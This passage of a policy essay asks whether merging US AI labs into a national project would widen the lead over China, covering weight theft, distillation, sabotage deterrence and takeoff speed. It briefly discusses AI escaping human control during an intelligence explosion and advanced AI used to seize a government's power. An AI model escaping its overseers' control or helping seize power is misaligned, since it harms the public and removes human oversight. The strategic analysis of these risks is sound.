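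Software would be a better comparison than bombs, but Bostrom notes that its lags are hard to measure because developers release it in stages. He gives a related example from mathematics, public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. British government cryptographers discovered its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

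Also, no company was selling nuclear products in 1942, so the government had no business to disrupt when it took over the field, and nobody else would have paid for Oak Ridge. By contrast, four American AI companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is about 2% of US GDP, or five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Government commitment multiplied spending on the bomb more than a hundredfold, while Berg and Ho expect pooling to give the largest AI project four to five times as much compute. The Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence that a merger would speed up AI.

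Selling AI models also makes secrecy harder. Until Hiroshima, the Soviet government could not be sure that a bomb was worth the cost, but Chinese labs can test each new American model on the day it goes on sale. A national project could stop selling its best models, but its rivals already know that training larger models produces better ones.

AI might also speed up its own development, which nuclear weapons could not do. American bombs did not help physicists think, and the stockpile grew only as fast as factories could build it. Shulman argues that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, a lead as long as those of the nuclear age could let the leader secure a lasting monopoly, with much less money spent and far fewer lives lost than if the United States had fought to keep its nuclear monopoly.

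## Could a rival steal from or sabotage a single national project?

A single national project would probably be harder to steal from than several separate labs, but rivals would also put more effort into stealing from it. If the Chinese government could not steal enough to keep up, and believed that the project would give the United States lasting dominance, it might try to disable the project instead.

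### What a rival could take

Model weights are the most valuable target. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, calls them the companies' crown jewels in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them hard but possible to smuggle out. A thief gets a model it can modify, without needing the team, the months of research or the money to train it. The follower then lags behind that model only by the time the theft took. But the lag grows again if the follower cannot build the next model, and a country with a tenth of the world's AI compute can run far fewer copies of the stolen one than the leader can.

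Research methods are easier to carry. Toner notes that a trade secret about training may fit in a sentence and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs. A rival that steals a method still has to train its own model, but it saves the time it would have spent on failed experiments, much as one fact about reactors saved Soviet physicists time in 1943.

A rival can also distill a model by training its own model on the outputs, which requires only an account with the company that sells the original. Distillation cannot reproduce the whole model, but it lets a developer shorten or skip some of the work of making training data.

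Thieves have already taken several kinds of secrets from AI companies. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and copied details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model.

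### Harder to rob, but worth more

In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons why one project would be more secure. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any single lab and access to the government's best protection.

But a single project would be a bigger prize and would attract more serious attacks, which might come before its defenses were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs would have had. To use invented numbers, if each of four labs had an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 59%. A merged project with a 20% risk would be much safer, but if stronger attacks tripled that risk to 60%, the merger would not have reduced the chance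 of a theft.

A theft from the merged project could also do more damage, because the project would keep the best methods of all four labs in one place. A thief who breaks into a separate lab gets only that lab's methods. The project could limit the damage by keeping its teams apart, but it would then lose some of the benefit of pooling their research.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of centralization on theft is unclear. They think centralization is more likely to keep weights away from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

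#### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers a lab could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
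| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Public evidence about the labs' security levels in 2026 is indirect, but it suggests they are closer to level 2 or 3 than to level 5. A lab at level 3 should usually stop insiders, but Ding, an insider at Google, took the files in 2022 and 2023. Google may have improved since. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most labs "remarkably lax". The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant mainly to stop non-state attackers and did not cover states that specifically targeted the company.

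Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. The need for that help is the best security argument for a national project, but the government could give the same help to separate labs. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the government could also set very high security standards and leave the companies to pay for meeting them, since the companies have so much money at stake. Merging the labs would help most if the government had too few security specialists to protect several labs at once.

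### The dispute over distillation

In an advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". CyberScoop lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They said the practice began by late 2024 at the latest and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to the Associated Press (2026). The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

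China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, called distillation a common and neutral technique, and said American companies distill Chinese models too. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had made a similar argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries commonly use the technique.

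There is good evidence that distillation is widespread. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million, so DeepSeek's share was tiny. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

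Distillation's effect on the gap between the countries is much less certain. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes a US official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and measured three to eight months in 2026, so it has not shrunk much since the distillation campaigns began. Distillation may still have kept it from widening as the United States restricted chip sales.

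Experiments suggest that distillation helps more with some skills than others. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small model on worked solutions from three commercial models. It then solved 52 to 55% of grade-school math problems, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On harder competition problems, the same method raised its score from 11% to between 12 and 16%. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) offers a possible explanation for today's larger models. Developers mostly use distilled data early in training, and the big improvements come later, when the model trains on problems whose answers a computer can check. This later training takes a lot of compute, which Chinese labs lack.

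#### Would state control stop it?

A national project could largely prevent distillation of its newest models by refusing to sell them, but it would give up the revenue and the economic benefits of wide use. If it kept selling them, it would face the same problem as the companies. Hiding a model's detailed reasoning from customers would help, but *The Distillation Game* shows that a student model can learn from summaries too. Stricter checks on accounts would also shut out some legitimate customers, as Toner warns.

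The government can act against distillation without merging AI labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions and export blacklisting are possible responses, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Fable 5 directive showed that officials can bar all foreigners from a privately owned model. If Chinese labs lost access to the outputs of American models, they could pay experts at home to write training examples, which *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes as slower and more expensive but feasible.

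Cutting off all these flows could benefit the leader greatly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that each month advances through its own research and closes about 10.6% of its capability gap with the leader by learning from the leader's work. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Solving Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months with half the flow and about 20 months with none. A leader that kept all its secrets could pause for about eight months longer before losing its lead.

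The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are illustrative figures that Gan chose from a scenario, and the 81% follows from them. The flow also includes published research and ordinary imitation, so stopping theft and distillation would remove only part of it. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* supports the basic idea that copying has limits. It mainly helps a lab catch up, and a lab with less compute can overtake the leader only by improving its own methods faster.

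### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Better security could make sabotage more likely. If China could no longer keep up by stealing, it would have to accept falling behind or stop the American project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any major power that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance would disable the rival's project rather than accept falling behind. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each country holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any bid for dominance.

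The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, though, a state would sabotage its rival's project before the rival has its weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

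For a threat of sabotage to work, a country must be able to tell that its rival is nearing dominance and be able to stop it, and it must act before it is too late. Barnett and Scher (2025) analyze these conditions in the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI. Merging a country's labs would affect all three conditions.

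A merger would make the project easier for a rival to find, but would make its progress harder to judge. The rival would have only one organization, and perhaps one enormous data center, to watch. But if the project stopped selling its models, the rival could no longer test them, and the project could begin automating its research without any change visible from outside the building.

Sabotage could halt the whole national effort if a country had merged its AI labs into one project, rather than stopping just one lab out of four. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the centralization needed for strict security would also make a project more vulnerable to a single attack. But a government would defend its own project better than companies defend theirs, and would be more likely to treat an attack on it as an act of war.

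More compute could shorten the time from the first warning to a decisive advantage. Suppose a dangerous project needs 12 months to succeed, and China needs four months to notice it and two to act. China then has six months to spare. If merging projects cut the time to success to seven months, and secrecy meant China took six months to notice, China would need eight months and have only seven. It would have to act before it was sure, or not act at all.

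These invented numbers illustrate how a merger could weaken deterrence while making an attack more likely. Barnett and Scher say the standoff needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. On RAND's scale, that means stopping short of level 5. A government that had merged its labs to protect their secrets would be unlikely to accept that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and respond.

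### Objections to MAIM

One objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth 100 and the project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 5 on average and stopping is worth 0, so racing is better unless *p* is above 95%.

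Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it does not stop a determined rival. Preparing for sabotage would use up the rival's resources, and milder interference would show that worse could follow. They also expect countries to turn to less threatening methods if only the most dangerous ones invite sabotage. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it means that malfunction is no longer assured, despite the name.

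Critics also doubt that governments would have enough time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that AI systems doing their own research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that if the warning came too late, countries could agree on an earlier red line. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make nearly the opposite criticism, questioning whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. The reply is that a short lead could grow very quickly once AI took over the research.

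Rehman et al. and Jason Ross Arnold worry that poor information could lead a country to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections, agreed escalation steps and regular talks. These measures work only if rivals cooperate closely, which is hardest when each suspects the other of seeking dominance.

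Past cases are limited evidence that a rival could sabotage a national AI project. Barnett and Scher cite the sabotage of nuclear programs in Iran (by the United States and Israel), Germany (by the Allies) and North Korea (by the United States). None of those countries had a large nuclear arsenal with which to respond. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage could work repeatedly, since a target can fix each weakness after an attack. They rate the risk of war as high both in their sabotage scenario and in one where the United States runs a national project, but the risk of losing control of AI as lower in the sabotage scenario, because the threat of sabotage would slow everyone down.

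### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to steal from it or attack it.

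An attack on a nuclear power would also threaten China's survival. Katzke and Futerman respond that Chinese leaders might expect to keep a limited attack from becoming a nuclear war, and might prefer the risk of one to permanent subjection. They cite a war game about AI races in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war with the leading country. The game shows that players find this reasoning persuasive, but unlike real leaders, they risk nothing by attacking.

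They see three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do
- the United States hides its progress
- China believes it can win the race

China's official priorities suggest that the first condition may be partly true now. But Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese leaders are not trying to build superintelligence, the United States has much less reason to race them to it. They also think secrecy would probably fail because a project of that size needs so much power, equipment and staff. The third condition requires a close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

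They add that an AI strong enough to defeat every other military would make other dangers worse. It would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and it would give whoever commanded it enormous power at home.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If a lone racer could expect 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

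Another of their examples shows why fear can still start a race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build it. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. They would hold back only if something lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%.

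The argument is weaker against people who expect AI to bring a large but gradual advantage. If they are right, China could respond by improving its own technology, so it would have less reason to attack, and the United States would have less reason to race. The argument applies most directly to supporters of a national project who hope for a lead that nobody can close. While China is only months behind and has some access to American methods and models, it can still hope to catch up. A merger that extended the lead to two years and ended the leaks would remove that hope, so the project would be most likely to provoke an attack if it worked as planned.

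## How does takeoff speed change what a lead is worth?

Whether an American lead could leave China unable to catch up depends on how fast AI improves while the lead lasts. A faster pace makes each month of the lead worth more, but it can also shorten the lead, because China may speed up too.

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

In his 2014 book, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual time gap between competitors. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He expects competitors to be a few months to a few years apart. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be under way at once, and none might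 ever get far ahead. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

Suppose two countries are six months apart and follow the same path. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes almost six months before the follower begins. If it lasts a year, the follower is halfway through when the leader finishes. If it lasts 20 years, the follower has only six months left.

The gap could also widen during the takeoff. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving themselves. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that before the crossover, most improvements come from the rest of the world, which should therefore be improving about as fast as the leader. After it, the leader's AI systems are better researchers than anyone else's, and they work only for the leader. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that this makes a decisive strategic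 advantage more likely even if the takeoff is not fast.

### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the others even in a gradual takeoff. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff think this is impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, started from a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

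Kokotajlo asked how many years of lead would have been decisive at the old speed of progress. He compared strength using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. In his judgment, the strongest country has several times in the past 300 years been at least 400 points stronger than the entire world of 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If 30 years was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo thought leads of that size were common among technology projects, and he saw a 30% or greater chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world.

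The estimate of 30 years is only an impression, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. He also equates a six-month lead during the takeoff with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but a speedup of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years. This arithmetic error favors his conclusion. Most of the corrected range is still long, but five years falls well short of his own standard.

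### The correction

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 ideas that nobody else has is a year ahead if the field finds 100 ideas a year. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead.

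In Kokotajlo's model, projects make progress by finding ideas, and each project can share an idea with everyone or hoard it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project hoards everything, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays the same. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

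If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, so they all share most of the acceleration equally. The leader still pulls slightly further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time shrinks quickly.

The table shows both cases with invented numbers. The leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, and the leader's total doubles every year. In the shared case, each project also finds ideas of its own, in proportion to the number it already has. The lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current total.

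| Year | Follower's ideas, all hoarded | Lead | Follower's ideas, 90% shared | Lead | Leader's ideas in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 7.3 months | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 12 months | 293 | 4.2 months | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 12 months | 685 | 2.4 months | 800 |
| 3 | 800 | 12 months | 1,477 | 1.3 months | 1,600 |

The lead starts at 7.3 months in the shared case because the follower can use the leader's public sources. After three years, the leader has 123 ideas that the follower lacks, up from 100, but this gap matters much less because each side now has around 1,500 ideas.

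Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. If most progress is shared, he wrote, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the 20th century. He still thought dominance was possible, because a known leader attracts talent and investment, and because leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he agreed that it might and called his model "a bit janky". The choice of measure matters in the hoarding case, where the gap grows from 100 ideas to 800 while the lead in months stays the same.

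### What a state could keep secret

A government could raise the share of its project's ideas that stay secret by ending publication, vetting staff and withholding its newest models. Extending the same example shows what different amounts of secrecy would be worth:

| Share of the leader's new ideas that stay secret | Lead after three years | Leader's ideas as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
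| 10% | 1.3 months | 1.08 |
| 30% | 2.0 months | 1.13 |
| 50% | 3.1 months | 1.21 |
| 90% | 8.5 months | 1.68 |
| 100% | 12 months | 2 |

Secrecy helps mostly when it is nearly complete. Raising secrecy from 10% to 50% adds less than two months, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds about nine. A national project that stopped half the leaks would therefore gain little in this model.

Kokotajlo guesses in his review that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. If it kept all its findings secret while everyone else published theirs, it would be roughly in the table's 30% row, with 13% more ideas than its nearest follower. That lead does not look decisive, so the company would need another advantage, such as better staff or more chips. A merged American project could do far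 more than 30% of the world's AI research, which would give it a larger lead if it could also keep its results secret.

The example assumes that secrecy has no downside for the leader. In practice, a company that won't sell its discoveries gives up income and may fall behind companies that sell theirs. A government is in a better position because it can fund research with taxes. But if China responded by keeping its own research secret, the American project would lose access to ideas that it now gets for free.

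#### Why a state is different from a company

Christiano has long doubted that a company could dominate the world by getting ahead in AI. In the discussion hosted by Grace, he noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He also thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He made an exception for a very fast change in ability, especially one that took the world by surprise.

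He sees major states differently. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. A state starts well ahead of a company. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output and spends the most on its armed forces, so it would need a much smaller multiple than 10,000.

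Nationalization could make the same technical lead more dangerous to other countries. If OpenAI is six months ahead, it has no army, and its own government can stop it. If the US government controls the project, the lead belongs to an organization that also has nuclear weapons, factories and the power to tax. Kokotajlo replies that a company could gain control of a government from within, for example by using advanced AI to lobby, and then use the government's power as its own.

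### Turning months into multiples of ability

Kokotajlo's correction explains how long a lead lasts, but not how much stronger it makes the leader. If ability doubles every *T* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead on the same path, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as able as the follower. With yearly doubling, a seven-month lead makes the leader 2^(7/12), or about 1.5, times as able.

| Ability doubles every | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead | 15-month lead |
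|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.8 times | 18 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times | about 33,000 times |

Three months is close to the latest measured gap between the United States and China, and seven months is the average since 2023. Fifteen months is near the top of the range that pooling might produce. Judging by the table, pooling would matter far more in a fast takeoff. With yearly doubling, extending the lead from seven months to 15 raises the leader's advantage from 1.5 times to 2.4 times. With monthly doubling, the same eight extra months multiply the advantage by 256.

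The 3.6-month figure comes from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report it as the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. A one-month doubling time would probably require an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers such an explosion more likely than he used to but "far from inevitable".

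The multiples in the table hold only if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, ability doubles every year, and a new public method then lets both countries double their ability every month. The leader is still 1.5 times as able, but the follower is now only about 18 days behind. To become 128 times as able, the leader would have to speed up seven months before the follower. So a fast takeoff raises the value of a lead much more when only the leader has what causes the speedup than when the cause is public.

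A faster takeoff might itself help protect the leader against spying. If a spy needs three months to steal a method and put it to use at home, a project whose ability doubles every year will have improved by about a fifth in that time, while one whose ability doubles every month will have improved eightfold. In the second case, the stolen method may already be out of date.

### Why task length is not military power

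In the 3.6-month row, a seven-month lead means that the leader's models can do tasks 3.8 times as long, which does not make the country 3.8 times as strong. METR measures how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that can do eight-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as useful as one that can do four-hour tasks, and it does not double a country's missile stockpile.

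Even within software, the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from two minutes to 30, then increases steadily. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

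The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on its older set of tasks. At 89 days, a seven-month lead would mean task lengths about 5.2 times as long, instead of 3.9 times.

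Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A country planning a war needs judgment as well as code, since nobody can check a strategy automatically before trying it.

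A better model also has to produce something that changes the outcome of a war. This could happen quickly in cyber operations, because the weapon is software, but submarines take much longer to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US Navy began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. An eight-month lead in AI would end long before the leader could design and build such a weapon, unless AI also sped up construction.

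Slow construction can also hurt the follower. If AI helped the leader find a weakness in an existing submarine or command system, the follower might need years to fix it. The leader could gain an advantage by exploiting the weakness during that time, without building a new fleet.

### Can a slightly weaker rival prevent dominance?

People who expect a short lead to be decisive usually expect an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's argument that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better than people. Rendall and colleagues describe how such AI might overcome even a nuclear power by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by helping to build an impenetrable missile defense. Nobody knows whether either is possible. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified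 fear of a first strike could make a country quicker to use its own weapons in a crisis.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being first would be enough for dominance. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of ability. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner dominance over everyone one level below, but progress could be too smooth for any single step to do this. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, dominance requires a wide gap, which being first to a milestone called AGI does not guarantee.

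A leader may find it hard to open a wide gap over a follower. Each advance may take more resources than the last, while the follower can learn from models that already exist. Theft and sabotage could narrow the gap further. Military strength also depends heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which AI may not be able to produce quickly while robotics lags behind.

The record so far supports them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in America and $9.3 billion in China, yet this advantage had not produced a lasting gap in ability. But AI was not yet doing most AI research in those years, so the record is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion.

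Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap quickly, but they argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. A country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls the systems that provide it. The intelligence explosion that would make a lead most valuable could therefore also prevent the leading country from using it.

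A lasting advantage is even harder to get. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A leading country might have six months in which it could win a war before the follower caught up. Under this stricter definition, it would have a decisive advantage only if it used those months to stop the follower from catching up, by force or the threat of force. The United States did not do this during its nuclear monopoly.

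Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first give a country a payoff of 4 for racing alone and 3 for holding back when its rival does too. Because they consider dominance uncertain, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a small chance that the rival might race would therefore make racing the better choice. To avoid this result, they also need a claim they defend separately, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

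## At which takeoff speeds would a state-controlled project pull ahead of foreign rivals?

A merged American project would probably widen its lead over China only if the merger came a year or more before the takeoff and China sped up much less than the United States. The wider lead would be decisive only if the takeoff was fast. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a fast takeoff is more likely to come soon, which would leave less time to merge beforehand.

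### A break-even model

A small formula shows how the main quantities interact. It is an illustration and not a forecast. All progress is in months of ordinary progress, meaning the distance AI advances in a month at the pace before any merger. When the takeoff begins, the merged project's lead is

*L* − *D* + (*m* − *r*)*T*

- *L* is the starting lead, here 7 months, the average gap since 2023
- *D* is the progress lost while the labs merge, here 4 months
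- *m* is the merged project's new pace, here 1.3 times the ordinary one
- *r* is the rival's pace after it has responded, here 1.1 times the ordinary one
- *T* is the number of months between the merger and the takeoff

The merger cuts the lead from seven months to three. The lead then grows by 0.2 months every month, reaching 4.2 months after half a year and 7.8 after two years. Without the merger, and with both countries at the ordinary pace, the lead would stay at seven months. The merged project therefore takes *D*/(*m* − *r*) = 4/0.2 = 20 months to regain that lead, and it never does if *r* is as high as *m*.

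| Changed value | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 24 months | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 7.8 | 20 months |
| *L* = 3 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 20 months |
| *D* = 2 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 10 months |
| *D* = 6 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 30 months |
| *m* = 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 40 months |
| *m* = 1.5 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 10 months |
| *r* = 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 13 months |
| *r* = 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 40 months |
| *r* = 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Never |

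The starting lead does not affect the break-even time, because the United States has that lead with or without a merger, but it does affect the risk of falling behind China. With a three-month lead, roughly the latest measured gap, the United States would fall a month behind China as soon as it merged its labs and would need five months to catch up.

The result is most sensitive to the difference between the two paces. Lowering the merged project's expected pace only from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the expected time for the merger to yield a net gain from 10 months to 40. The work on pooling gives only rough support for *m*, and nobody has measured *D* or *r*.

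Some realistic changes to the assumptions would shorten the merger's break-even time. China would lose time merging its own labs, and if it lost two months, the break-even time would fall to 10 months. If China took a year to respond, the break-even time would fall to 14 months. If China was going to speed up to 1.1 anyway, that speedup would not count against the merger, and the break-even time would be 13 months.

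Pooling chips gives a one-time jump, perhaps worth two to seven months, and no lasting increase in pace, which makes the merged project much less likely to pull ahead. A pace of 1.3 adds 7.2 months in two years, so the project would use up even the largest jump in about that time. If pooling added only two months, the project would never recover the four it had lost.

### Why the timing is awkward

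A merger needs time to lengthen the American lead, but a lead of a few months is decisive only if progress then becomes very fast. Suppose AI's ability doubles every month during the takeoff and China stays the same number of months behind. Without a merger, the seven-month lead makes American systems 128 times as able as Chinese ones. A merger two years before the takeoff raises this to 223 times, while a merger six months before lowers it to 18. If ability doubles only once a year, the three figures are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.3, so the merger makes little difference.

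The best situation for a merger is therefore a long wait followed by a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives two reasons to think this combination is unlikely. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is likely to be quick. Second, if improvements in AI turn out to be hard to find, advanced AI will arrive later and progress more slowly once it does.

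A government could still get the timing right by merging its labs years in advance. But it would have to disrupt a successful industry before it had much evidence that a takeoff was coming. By the time the evidence was strong, the government might have less than 20 months left.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

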